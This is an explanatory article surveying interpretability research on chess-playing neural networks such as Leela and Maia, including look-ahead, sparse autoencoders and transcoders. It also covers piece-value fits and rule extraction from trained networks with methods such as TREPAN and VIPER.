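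Information about the later moves still supports the capture at the end. When the researchers cut the special link in layer 12, the final probability of the winning move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network had done some of the right calculation, but something else outweighed it.

The value output also misjudges this position, giving Black a 96% chance of losing. When the network evaluates the position after the queen capture, it gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning, but after the queen's retreat to c8, it gives Black a 98.9% chance of losing. A program that tried each move and compared the values would therefore find the mate at once.

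### The 8,648 forgotten puzzles

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Sandmann and colleagues took 8,648 such puzzles from the same Lichess collection. In each, the correct move was the favourite at some earlier layer but not at the last. They chose hard puzzles with forced replies, much as Jenner and colleagues had, and required Leela to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% probability once it reached the position where that move is played. A similar selection of puzzles that Leela solved contained 23,601, so these failures aren't rare.

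As the queen capture shows, a move can be the favourite at an early layer for a poor reason, so the researchers checked for look-ahead. In the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test, they replaced the numbers on the squares of later moves. Replacing those on the third move's square had a clear effect in 85.9% of the puzzles. They then took the puzzles with a clear effect where the correct move was still the favourite at layer 13. Cutting the single link in layer 12 removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other links.

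So look-ahead produced the correct answer in at least some of the puzzles. It may have done so in many more, because information can reach the first move's square by other routes. When the researchers also cut the corresponding link in a second head, the figure rose to 44.4%. But Leela may have ranked some of the remaining moves first because of simple preferences, such as its preference for captures.

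The value output favored the position after the correct move in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles. It evaluated the board after the move had been played, when part of the calculation was already done, so this result does not show that it had solved the puzzle from the starting position. At the start of the puzzle, it gave the player an average 21.6% chance of winning and a 36.3% chance of losing. After the correct move, the chance of winning rose to 75.6%.

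### A preference for safety

The last layers' preference for safe play may be what outweighs the calculation. To measure that preference, Sandmann and colleagues used concepts from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation. If $\Delta c_m$ is the change in a concept after move $m$, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives the move, then the layer's preference for the concept is

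$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Suppose a layer gives 80% probability to an attacking move that lowers the player's king safety by 0.5 and 20% to a defensive move that raises it by 0.5. The layer's preference for king safety is the weighted average of these changes, −0.3. If a later layer reverses the probabilities, its preference is +0.3. This measures which moves a layer favours, while a probe tests whether the layer contains information about the concept. By this measure, the shift from attack to defence comes in the late layers.

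To counteract this preference, the researchers pushed the activations in a direction calculated from ordinary positions rather than puzzles. Reducing the network's sensitivity to the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved. The same change recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Random directions did much worse on average.

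This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes. However, the push was large, at half the usual length of the layer's activations. With it, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. The push therefore did more than restore solutions the network had already found, which supports the suspicion that it makes the network more aggressive in general, and this could hurt its play in ordinary games.

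The last layer is useful overall, since reading the move from layer 13 instead avoids some of the mistakes but lowers the network's rating by about 600 points. Cautious moves are usually right in chess, and the network seems to play them even in the rare positions where they are wrong.

The training target doesn't explain the errors either. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move got 93.1% of the visits on average, so the network would have learned to play the solution if these positions had appeared in training. The positions probably never appeared, and a network that uses one set of weights for all of chess can't fit every position perfectly.

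### Tactical puzzles and a single network

The best evidence for look-ahead comes from puzzles with one winning move and a mostly forced line. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In a quiet position, several moves may be about equally good and the opponent may have many reasonable replies, so researchers have no single third move to look for. Their methods therefore can't easily show whether the network is calculating. Most of a game consists of quiet positions, and much of what players hope to learn from AlphaZero concerns them.

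All three studies also ran their main experiments on the same network, apart from a little extra training that let it work without earlier positions. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks of different sizes, but did not repeat their tests of the cause on them. AlphaZero's network has no attention heads to carry information across the board in one step, so any procedure it has for looking ahead would have to work differently. McGrath and colleagues' probes for mate threats suggest that AlphaZero's network looks ahead a little, but don't show how.

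### Whether people could use the procedure

A network's move may not show what it has computed. Someone who studied Leela's policy in the puzzle above would learn to retreat the queen, even though a capture forces mate. Someone who looked only at the layer with the correct calculation would also be misled, because they would expect a move that the network doesn't play. Players who study the full engine's games are less likely to be misled, because with enough search the engine recovers solutions that the network computed but didn't play.

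The known part of Leela's procedure is to consider a forcing move and the obvious reply, find a strong next move, check what the piece would do from its new square, and count the result in favour of the first move. Chess teachers already tell pupils to do this, but Leela does it for many moves at once, using 1.5 million attention weights. A person calculating one weight per second would need 17 days of nonstop work for a single position. Like Michie's tiny endgame program, the procedure can be simple to understand but impossible for a person to carry out.

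A player would gain more from knowing how Leela selects which later moves to consider. The experiments started with the correct third move and found where the network stores it, but did not show how the network selects it from dozens of possibilities. If the network uses thousands of small patterns, as a master seems to, a player would have to learn those patterns before the procedure was of much use.

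## Breaking a chess network into small readable parts

To find out how Leela selects the later moves it considers, researchers need to divide its computation into parts small enough to understand one at a time. Neurons, the units that each produce a single activation, are the obvious parts, but a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. It might be active when a knight can give check, when a rook stands in a corner, and in certain pawn endings, so no single label would describe it.

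### Three features in two neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 study of very small networks, shows that a network can store more features than it has neurons. In the paper, a feature is a property of the input, such as "the enemy king is in check", that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. Two neurons span a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap with the others. Storing features along overlapping directions is called superposition.

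As an invented example, suppose two neurons store three features, with directions 120° apart:

$$w_{\text{pin}}=(1,\;0)\qquad w_{\text{fork}}=(-0.5,\;0.87)\qquad w_{\text{back rank}}=(-0.5,\;-0.87)$$

In a position with only a fork, the neurons have the values −0.5 and 0.87. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each value by the corresponding number in the feature's direction and adds the results, which gives 1 for the fork and −0.5 for each of the other two features. If the layer then replaces negative numbers with zero, it recovers the fork exactly. Someone looking only at the first neuron could not tell a fork from a weak back rank, since both give −0.5.

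The scheme fails when features occur together. A pin and a fork together produce the values 0.5 and 0.87, from which the layer reads each feature at half strength. When all three features are present, they cancel and both values are zero, just as when none is present. Superposition therefore suits features that are usually absent, as most chess tactics are.

Superposition can also mislead linear probes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a neuron that stores two features, one as +1 and the other as −1. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, can never account for more than half of the variation in either feature. A decoder that replaces negative numbers with zero recovers both almost perfectly if the features are rare. So when a probe scores badly, as McGrath and colleagues' probes did on some pawn concepts, the network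 may still represent the concept.

### Learning the directions from examples

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that looks for these directions without a list of concepts. It converts a layer's activations $h$ into a longer list of feature strengths $z$, then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(Uh+b)\qquad\qquad \hat h = Dz+c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of $D$ is one feature's direction. Training adjusts $U$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ to reduce

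$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises activity, so only a few features are active at once. In the two-neuron example, a perfect result would be three features that match the three original directions. People then try to name each feature by looking at the positions where it is most active.

Yoann Poupart took a first step with Leela in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*. Like Schut and colleagues, he compared positions from the search's best line with positions from a worse one. He divided the features into a common group $c$ and a contrasting group $d$, and added this penalty:

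$$\sum_i |c_i^+-c_i^-|+\sum_i d_i^+d_i^-$$

The plus and minus signs mark the better and worse lines. The penalty pushes common features to be equally strong in both lines and contrasting features to be active in only one. The contrasting features should therefore show what the better plan adds.

The contrasting features were only slightly more useful than the common features for picking out positions from the better line. When a probe used the contrasting features, 57.5% of its picks were right, compared with 54.1% for the common features. Poupart presents one feature that seems to concern the king's safety and another that seems to concern threats by rooks, but he says he cherry-picked them. Some of the common features were active almost only on particular lines of play, and he compares these features to look-up tables.

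A computer can check whether a chess feature matches its label, which is much harder with features of ordinary language. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used such checks to compare hundreds of autoencoders on a language model that had learned chess only from written lists of moves. Many features detected only particular pieces of text. Others correctly identified something on the board at least 95% of the time, such as a knight on f3 or a rook attacking a queen anywhere. The researchers scored each autoencoder partly by how many concepts from their own list it contained, so a feature for an unknown chess idea would not have raised the score. They acknowledge that this measure depends on their preconceptions.

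### Replacing every part of Leela

An autoencoder describes what a layer contains but not how the layer computed it. In April 2026, Rui Lin and colleagues tried to follow the computation from the board to the move in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They studied a Leela network with 15 layers and 1,024 numbers per square. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between squares, and a feed-forward part, which processes each square's numbers separately. The researchers trained a readable substitute for each part.

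The substitute for a feed-forward part is a transcoder. It resembles an autoencoder, but it takes the part's input $x$ and predicts the output:

$$z=\text{TopK}(W_E\,x+b_E)\qquad\qquad \hat y=W_D\,z+b_D$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Here $K$ was 30, so only 30 of the layer's 16,384 features account for what the feed-forward part adds on each square.

The substitute for attention also has 16,384 features per layer, each of which carries a single number between squares. Its strength on square $i$ is

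$$z_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,(w\cdot x_j)$$

where $w\cdot x_j$ is the number it reads from square $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the weight with which that number reaches square $i$. The separate terms of the sum show where the information came from. A feature on h7 might get nearly all its strength from a bishop on d3, for example.

The substitutes reproduced more than 60% of the variation in each part's output. The features may therefore miss much of the computation, especially in the middle layers, where the attention substitutes were least accurate.

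Three players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored from 1 to 5 how consistent each feature's most active squares were. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and ordinary neurons 2.05. The players did not know whether they were scoring a transcoder feature or a neuron. They scored the attention features without seeing where the information came from, which probably made those features harder to understand.

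However, people can find patterns that mean nothing. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with a language model in which people saw patterns in the top examples for 82% of random directions, about as often as for the model's own coordinates. The low score for Leela's neurons shows that the players did not find consistency everywhere, but random directions would have been a stricter control.

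### Checking the labels

For a stricter test, Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for each of 21 labelled features and checked how well it matched the squares where the feature was active. Precision is the share of a feature's active squares that fit its rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule that are active for that feature.

| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
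| Opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Square where the player's queen or rook can give mate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Check that costs the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Square where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Square that the network's preferred move starts from | 88.0% | 1.7% |

Low precision means that a feature also responds to things its label doesn't cover. For the feature labeled as the opponent's mate threats, a third of the activity falls on squares without such a threat. Low recall means that the label is too broad. The feature in the last row is active on fewer than one in 50 of the squares that fit its label, so it must represent something much narrower that nobody has named.

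The researchers attribute low recall mostly to splitting, where several narrow features each cover part of a broad concept. Splitting could reflect distinctions that Leela uses, but the method can also create it. Shi and colleagues describe a test on data generated from two features, in which a randomly built set of 1,000 features achieved a better combination of error and sparsity than the best set of two.

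A feature can also come to represent part of what another feature stands for, which researchers call absorption. Suppose one feature stands for a check and another for a knight fork that includes a check. When such a fork appears, both are active at strength 1, and the penalty on activity is 2. If the fork feature's direction also includes the direction for a check, the fork feature can reconstruct the activations alone, and the penalty falls to 1. The check feature is then inactive on these forks, even if the network treats them like any other check. A limit of 30 active features has a similar effect, because combining two features leaves room for another.

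### A missed mate in one

To find which features lead to a move, Lin and colleagues removed each active feature in turn and measured how much the move's probability changed. They kept the 200 most influential features, then removed each of these and measured how much the strength of later features changed. This gave them a map of links from the board to the move.

The main example is a position where White's queen on h3 can take a pawn on h7 and give checkmate. The bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's rook on f7 can't recapture because Black's own knight on g7 is in the way. The network finds a mate in one 99.6% of the time, but here it gives the mating move a probability of only 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to capturing the knight with a pawn and 26.1% to taking on d7 with the queen.

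The map contains the right tactical facts. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When the researchers cut the links between those squares, the probability of the mating move fell to 23.4%. It fell to 0.7% when they subtracted twice the features' normal contribution, but that does more than remove the information, so the fall to 23.4% is a better measure of how much the network depends on these features.

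Another feature marks squares that the black rook covers, and it is active on g7 but not on h7. The researchers copied its activity to h7, as though the rook defended the pawn. The probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%, and a later feature for the knight blocking the rook switched off. This is good evidence that the feature represents the squares the rook covers, because a real defence of h7 should have both effects.

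Researchers traced the network's failure to choose the mating move to a white pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. The network chose the mating move when they removed the pawn from the board, and also when they left the pawn there but removed the feature that detects it.

| Move | Original | Pawn removed | Pawn's feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
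| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The proposed explanation is that the pawn protects the queen on h3, which makes the network less likely to move the queen. Removing the pawn's feature weakened a feature for queen exchanges by 37%, and that feature tends to be stronger when the queen is protected. The pawn also affects where the network predicts checks from a black rook. Without it, a feature for such checks moves from g2 to g7, which may make the pawn capture there look dangerous.

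The two ways of removing the pawn have nearly the same effect, so its role is clear, but the explanation for that role is much weaker. Directly suppressing the queen-exchange feature raised the probability of mate by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 62 for removing the pawn's feature. Copying the rook feature to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points, out of a fall of about 35. The effects of several small changes may not add up, but most of how the pawn leads to the wrong move remains unexplained.

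### Features on single squares

Lin and colleagues chose which features to label, so we can't tell from their examples how many of the others make sense. Monroe and colleagues offer a fairer sample from Maia-3, a recent version of the program that imitates human players. They trained a transcoder with 8,192 features across two of the network's middle layers. Because the network treats each square separately, they could see where on the board a feature was active. Some features seemed meaningless when the researchers looked only at whole positions, but became clear once they knew which square the feature was active on.

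The paper shows the first 20 features from each layer, in arbitrary order. It gives a description or verdict for 38 of them. Of these, 31 have a label and the other seven are wholly or partly uninterpretable. One feature marks a knight pinned by a bishop, another a king at risk of back-rank mate, and another a square from which a knight can give check. Some labels are less convincing, such as "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option", which looks like two ideas in one feature.

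The sample probably makes the network look more readable than it is. The researchers picked these two layers partly because they seemed the easiest to interpret, and they describe the work as preliminary. They don't report precision or recall. Maia-3 learned to predict human moves, so its features should resemble human ideas more closely than those of a network that learned from its own search.

### The same network at different strengths

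Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input, so researchers can make it imitate a beginner or an expert without changing its weights. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used this to ask where in the network the work happens. He studied attention heads instead of sparse features. For moves that fork the king and queen, he switched off each of the 128 heads in turn and measured the change in the move's score. If $m_\ell$ is the total change from the heads in layer $\ell$, the average depth of the work is

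$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

When he raised the rating from 700 to 2500, this depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by other pieces. The early layers still contributed. One head in layer 2 had about the same effect at every rating, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times as influential on knight forks. In an invented example, if layer 2 contributes 3 units and layer 5 contributes 1, the average depth is 2.75. If layer 5's contribution rises to 3 units and layer 2's stays the same, the average depth becomes 3.5.

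Litman compares this to the finding that expert players plan further ahead. But his puzzles give little support for a link to longer calculation, since the depth increased no more for mates in three than for mates in one. It also increased by 0.2 to 0.3 layers for blunders, so part of the change is unrelated to good moves. Still, the result means a map of the network at one rating may leave out heads that matter at another.

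A network can play badly even when it has the relevant concept. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier version, Maia-2, in positions where it blunders at a low rating and finds the best move at a high one. Linear probes for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate at every rating. The researchers then strengthened the sparse features most closely associated with the relevant concept in each position. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%.

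This is the broadest evidence that sparse features for human concepts can change a chess network's moves, because it comes from many positions and includes a random control. However, the researchers had to supply the relevant concept. Maia-2 also learned from players of all strengths and uses the same weights to imitate each of them, so the result doesn't mean that human beginners know these concepts and fail to use them. But it suggests that naming a concept in a lesson may be of little use unless students also learn when to base a move on that concept.

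### What a player could learn from the features

Players already know nearly everything that has a label, such as knights, pins, forks and weak back ranks. The missed mate teaches only that one should look for checkmate first. A more promising example from Lin and colleagues is a knight sacrifice on e5, the only move that keeps White's advantage. They think even a player rated above 2100 might miss it. Judging by the features behind it, the move opens a file for a rook, prepares a queen check on f7 and helps White develop a bishop. A good coach could give the same reasons after seeing the move, but the features provide some evidence that these considerations also led the network to choose it.

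The number of features is a further obstacle. Each of the 15 layers has two substitutes with 16,384 features each, for a total of 491,520. A player who learned ten a day, the rate at which a master might acquire chunks, would need about 135 years to learn them all. The researchers chose this total, and many features probably overlap, so it doesn't measure Leela's chess knowledge. A player also wouldn't need every feature to understand one position. But different moves mostly depend on different features. Among the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves, the average overlap was only 7%, so explaining one move does little to explain the other.

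The familiar labels are defensible because this work has so far aimed to verify the method. Researchers can check a feature for knights against the board, and a method that could not find knights would be no use for finding anything new. Lin and colleagues call their study exploratory and argue that, unlike probes, features can reveal ideas that nobody defined in advance. But precision is perfect for knights and only about 65% to 75% for most of the tactical features they tested, and an idea that has escaped grandmasters is likely to be more complicated than a tactic such as a skewer.

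An unnamed feature has no rule to check it against, so researchers can't use precision and recall to confirm that it represents a real idea. They could instead show players a few dozen positions with the feature's active squares marked, then ask them to mark the squares where it would be active in new positions. Players who could do this would have learned to recognise something they have no name for, and researchers could check their later games to see whether this skill helped them.

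## Fitting rules and formulas to a trained network

Nobody could learn Lin and colleagues' half a million features. Another approach ignores the network's parts and looks for a short set of rules or formulas that gives nearly the same outputs. If a page of rules reproduced AlphaZero's evaluations, people could learn those rules without understanding what happens inside the network.

### Five numbers for the pieces

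One very short description of AlphaZero's chess consists of five numbers, the values of the pieces. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, took 10,000 games that AlphaZero had played against itself at about one second per move. They predicted the result from the differences in piece counts alone:

$$g(s)=\tanh(w_0+w_Pd_P+w_Nd_N+w_Bd_B+w_Rd_R+w_Qd_Q)$$

Here $d_N$ is the player's number of knights minus the opponent's, and the other differences are defined the same way. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, which is also the range of AlphaZero's value output. The weights $w$ are the ones that gave the smallest average squared error against the actual results. Dividing a piece's weight by the pawn's weight gives the piece's value in pawns.

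| Values | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Grandmaster Larry Kaufman | 1 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 5 | 9.75 |
| AlphaZero's games | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |

AlphaZero's piece values are close to the ones beginners learn, but small differences can change which side gains from a trade. Trading a bishop and a knight for a rook and a pawn is even by the textbook values. By Kaufman's values, the bishop and knight are worth 0.75 pawns more than the rook and pawn, while by AlphaZero's they are worth 0.25 pawns less.

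These numbers describe AlphaZero's games more directly than its network, because the fit doesn't use the network's value output. McGrath and colleagues later fitted piece counts to that output. The games may also distort the values. AlphaZero tends to give up a piece when it gets something in return, so the side with fewer pieces often has compensation, which would make the lost piece look less valuable. Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating the values as a gold standard, partly because AlphaZero's games are longer and less diverse than human games.

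The researchers also trained AlphaZero on nine variants of chess. In one, pawns can also move sideways, and the same method gives a knight a value of only 1.8 pawns, a bishop 1.98, a rook 2.99 and a queen 5.92. AlphaZero often gives up a knight or bishop for two pawns in this variant, which would normally be a bad trade in standard chess. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later article on the same work, offers the values as a guide for new players. They fit on one line and a player can use them immediately, though the researchers did not test whether they help.

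### A bishop on the wrong colour

Suppose White has a king on b6, a pawn on a5 and a bishop on e5, and Black has only a king on a8. By AlphaZero's values, White is 4.33 pawns ahead. If a pawn's weight were 0.2 (an invented figure) and $w_0$ were zero, the formula would predict tanh(0.87), or about 0.70, which is close to a win.

The position is a draw. If it is Black's turn, the king has no legal move and is not in check, which is stalemate. If it is White's turn, White still can't force the king out of the corner, because that would take a check on a8, a light square, and this bishop moves only on dark squares. If the bishop stands one square lower, on e4, the piece count is the same, but the bishop gives check along the diagonal. The black king then has to leave the corner, and the pawn becomes a queen three moves later.

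Players learn this exception as a rule about bishops and rook's pawns, and a programmer could add it to the formula. Other positions need other corrections, and many of them are harder to state. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) calculates each piece's contribution to Stockfish's evaluation of a particular position. The method removes many combinations of pieces and averages how much a given piece changes the evaluation. In one position, a white rook with open lines contributes 0.56 to White's chances, while a black rook hemmed in by pawns contributes 0.32 to Black's. In another, a white pawn helps Black because it blocks possible checkmates.

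The pieces' contributions add up to the engine's evaluation, but they apply only to that position. Calculating them can take 10,000 altered boards, and the next position needs a new set. A piece's contribution is also not the same as the change in evaluation from removing it from the actual board, because the method averages over boards where other pieces are missing too.

In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) used the simpler definition, in which a piece's value is the change in Stockfish's evaluation when that piece alone is removed. They computed 12 million values from grandmaster games. The typical values were 3.29 pawns for a knight, 3.54 for a bishop, 3.77 for a rook and only 5.14 for a queen. They suspect the queen's value is so low because Stockfish now ties its evaluation to the chance of winning. A player who has lost the equivalent of a knight is probably already losing,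 so losing more material makes less difference. A queen's value therefore depends heavily on what the formula has to predict.

Tang and colleagues also trained networks to predict these values. The simplest took only a piece's type, colour and square as input, following *On The Value of Chess Squares* (Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues, 2023). Anything such a network learns would fit in a table of 608 numbers, one for each possible combination. The best network of this kind had an average error of 0.78 pawns on games between grandmasters. A network that was also given the rest of the board reduced the error to 0.65 pawns, but the part that makes the final prediction has more than 1.2 million weights.

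The larger network valued a black bishop on g7 at 4.5 pawns when it faced a solid chain of white pawns, and at 9.5 when it supported an attack along an open diagonal. The simple network gave both bishops 5.4. The larger network is more accurate, but nobody can tell from its weights why it assigns a particular value, which is also true of the engine it imitates.

### Rules from networks in the 1990s

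Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks long before AlphaZero. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, made extraction easier by building the networks from rules. One of their tasks was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. They started with 14 rules from the biological literature. These rules were so strict that they rejected all 53 promoters in the data. Towell and Shavlik turned the rules into a network, with strong links for the conditions each rule mentioned and weak links for other possible conditions, and then trained the network to adjust the links.

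To turn the network back into rules, their program groups each unit's incoming links by strength and gives every link in a group the group's average strength. It drops groups that make no difference to whether the unit switches on, then retrains the units' thresholds. Finally, it writes each unit as a rule of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold".

In one example, a unit has three links of strength 6.1 and four of strength 1.1. If its threshold is 11, one strong link and all four weak ones are not enough, since they add up to 10.5, but two strong links are, since they add up to 12.2. The weak links therefore never affect the result, and the rule is "at least two of the three conditions with strong links".

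The extracted rules matched the network's answers on 99% of the training examples for promoters and 93% for a second DNA task. The program reduced the promoter network's roughly 3,000 links to fewer rules than the original 14, with about the same total number of conditions. An older method that searched for every sufficient combination of conditions produced 322 rules and matched the network's answers less often. Towell and Shavlik call their rules "somewhat murky" but far easier to understand than the network.

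The rules agreed with the network much less often on examples it got wrong, only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% in the second task. They captured what the network had learned about DNA much better than they captured its peculiarities. A chess player might not mind losing a network's mistakes, but the same kind of simplification could also remove the rare correct judgements that make a superhuman player worth studying.

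The method also relies on units roughly keeping the meanings people gave them before training. AlphaZero's network started with random weights, so its units had no such meanings. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* avoids this problem with TREPAN, a program that queries the network as a black box and builds a decision tree that imitates its outputs.

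TREPAN can invent as many examples as it needs, and it considers at least 1,000 before choosing each question. Its questions can also take the "at least M of N" form. To decide which branch $n$ to extend next, it calculates

$$\text{reach}(n)\times(1-\text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the share of examples that arrive at the branch and fidelity is how often the tree agrees with the network there. If 40% of examples reach one branch with 95% agreement, the score is 0.02. If 10% reach another with 70% agreement, the score is 0.03, so TREPAN extends the second branch.

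Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions and tested them on new examples.

| Task | Agreement with the network | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Voting records in Congress | 95.9% | 11.2 |
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 9.2 |

For protein-coding DNA, an ordinary decision tree built from the data used 155 questions and was slightly less accurate than TREPAN's tree, which used ten. TREPAN needed fewer questions partly because its questions were longer, with 36 conditions in total.

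Chess would be much harder for TREPAN. In these tasks the network only chooses between categories such as "promoter" and "not a promoter", while a chess position often has 30 or more legal moves. TREPAN also generates examples by choosing each feature separately at random. In chess, this would produce mostly illegal or absurd positions, where the network's outputs are poor evidence of how it plays real games.

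### Decision trees that play games

A tree that plays a game can also make a mistake that leads to situations the network would never have reached, so it has no examples of what to do next. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced a program called VIPER to deal with this. VIPER first fits a tree to the network's choices in games the network has played. The tree then plays, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in every state the tree reached. VIPER adds these examples to the earlier ones, fits a new tree and repeats the process, then keeps the best tree.

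VIPER also gives more weight to states where the choice matters. The weight of a state $s$ is

$$V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the network's expected score from that state and $Q(s,a)$ is its expected score if it first takes action $a$. If every action leads to about the same score, the tree can afford to disagree with the network. If one action loses the game, the state gets a large weight.

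| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Making a simulated robot run | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The smallest decision tree checks one condition and then pushes the cart left or right, a rule anyone can learn. The tree for Atari Pong is much larger, although it takes only seven numbers as input, such as the position and speed of the ball. AlphaZero takes 7,616 numbers as input.

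These scores don't show that the trees make the same choices as the networks, so *MoËT* (2019), a later study of such trees, measures agreement separately from score. In the simplified Pong game, Bastani and colleagues used a program that checks all possible starting states and found that the tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and missed it. The original network did not make this mistake. After they added one question to the top of the tree, the program proved that the tree never loses. Their main aim was to make such proofs possible, but a tree that a computer can check easily may still be too long for a person to learn.

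### The cost of a closer match

For any way of writing rules, the best possible agreement with a network $f$ at length $L$ is

$$F(L)=\max_{|r|\le L}\Pr\bigl[r(s)=f(s)\bigr]$$

where $r$ is a set of rules, $|r|$ is its length and $s$ is a typical position. Agreement can't fall as the limit rises, since longer descriptions include all the shorter ones. What matters for a human learner is how high it gets before the rules become too long to use.

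The last improvements in play can require a much larger decision tree. In Atari Pong, VIPER needed 31 nodes to tie its opponent on average, 127 to win by 20 points, and 769, about six times as many, to win by the maximum of 21. An older method needed 7,967 nodes for the same perfect score, so tree size also depends on how well the method searches. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are still not the best possible for their size.

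Even rules that match a network perfectly may be of little use to people. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's deep trees are explainable, because a computer can list the conditions behind any action, but not interpretable, because people can't carry out the computation themselves. Richer questions make a tree shorter, but they take more work to answer. Shapiro's rules for a pawn ending were short partly because one question, about a skewer, required looking several moves ahead. A short program written by a language model has the same problem if it calls a chess engine.

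Small disagreements also add up over a chess game. If a set of rules picked the network's move 95% of the time, independently on each turn, it would match all 40 moves of a game only 13% of the time. At 99%, it would match them all 67% of the time. Many of the differing moves would be just as good as the network's, but a few could lose the game. VIPER's weighting would be valuable in chess because a measure of agreement that treats all positions equally doesn't separate harmless differences from losing ones.

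### Physical laws and clock arithmetic

Outside games, researchers have sometimes replaced a network, or a large part of one, with a short formula and lost almost no accuracy. Cranmer and colleagues did this for physics in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020). They trained networks on simulations of moving particles. Each network computed a list of numbers for every pair of particles, then added up the lists for each particle to predict its acceleration. The researchers penalised long lists, so the network had to summarise each interaction in as few numbers as possible. After training, those numbers closely matched a stretched and rotated version of the forces between the particles.

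The researchers then used symbolic regression, a search through formulas made of variables, constants and operations such as multiplication. The program looks for formulas that reproduce the network's numbers and prefers short ones. To choose between them, it compares how much the error falls with how much longer the formula gets:

$$-\frac{\Delta\log(\text{error})}{\Delta(\text{length})}$$

Suppose the best formula with five symbols has an error of 0.5, the best with seven has 0.01 and the best with nine has 0.0099. Going from five to seven symbols scores 1.96, and going from seven to nine scores 0.005, so the search should stop at seven. Cranmer and colleagues recovered several of the force laws behind the simulations in this way, including an inverse-square law like gravity.

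Nanda, Chan and colleagues found an exact procedure in a small transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. The researchers found that it treats numbers as angles on a circle, as a clock does with hours, and adds them by rotating. Its score for each possible answer $c$ to $a+b$ is approximately

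$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where $k$ takes five values and $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each wave. Every wave reaches its peak at the correct answer. One slow wave would not be enough, because with $k=1$ the neighbouring answer scores 0.998 against 1 for the correct one. With $k=52$ the neighbour scores −0.97, so adding several waves makes the correct answer stand out.

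This formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. When the researchers removed everything except the five waves from the outputs, the network's predictions improved slightly. So the network uses this procedure, and people can read it from the network and state it. But it's not much use to a person, who doesn't need cosines to add 100 and 50 and subtract 113.

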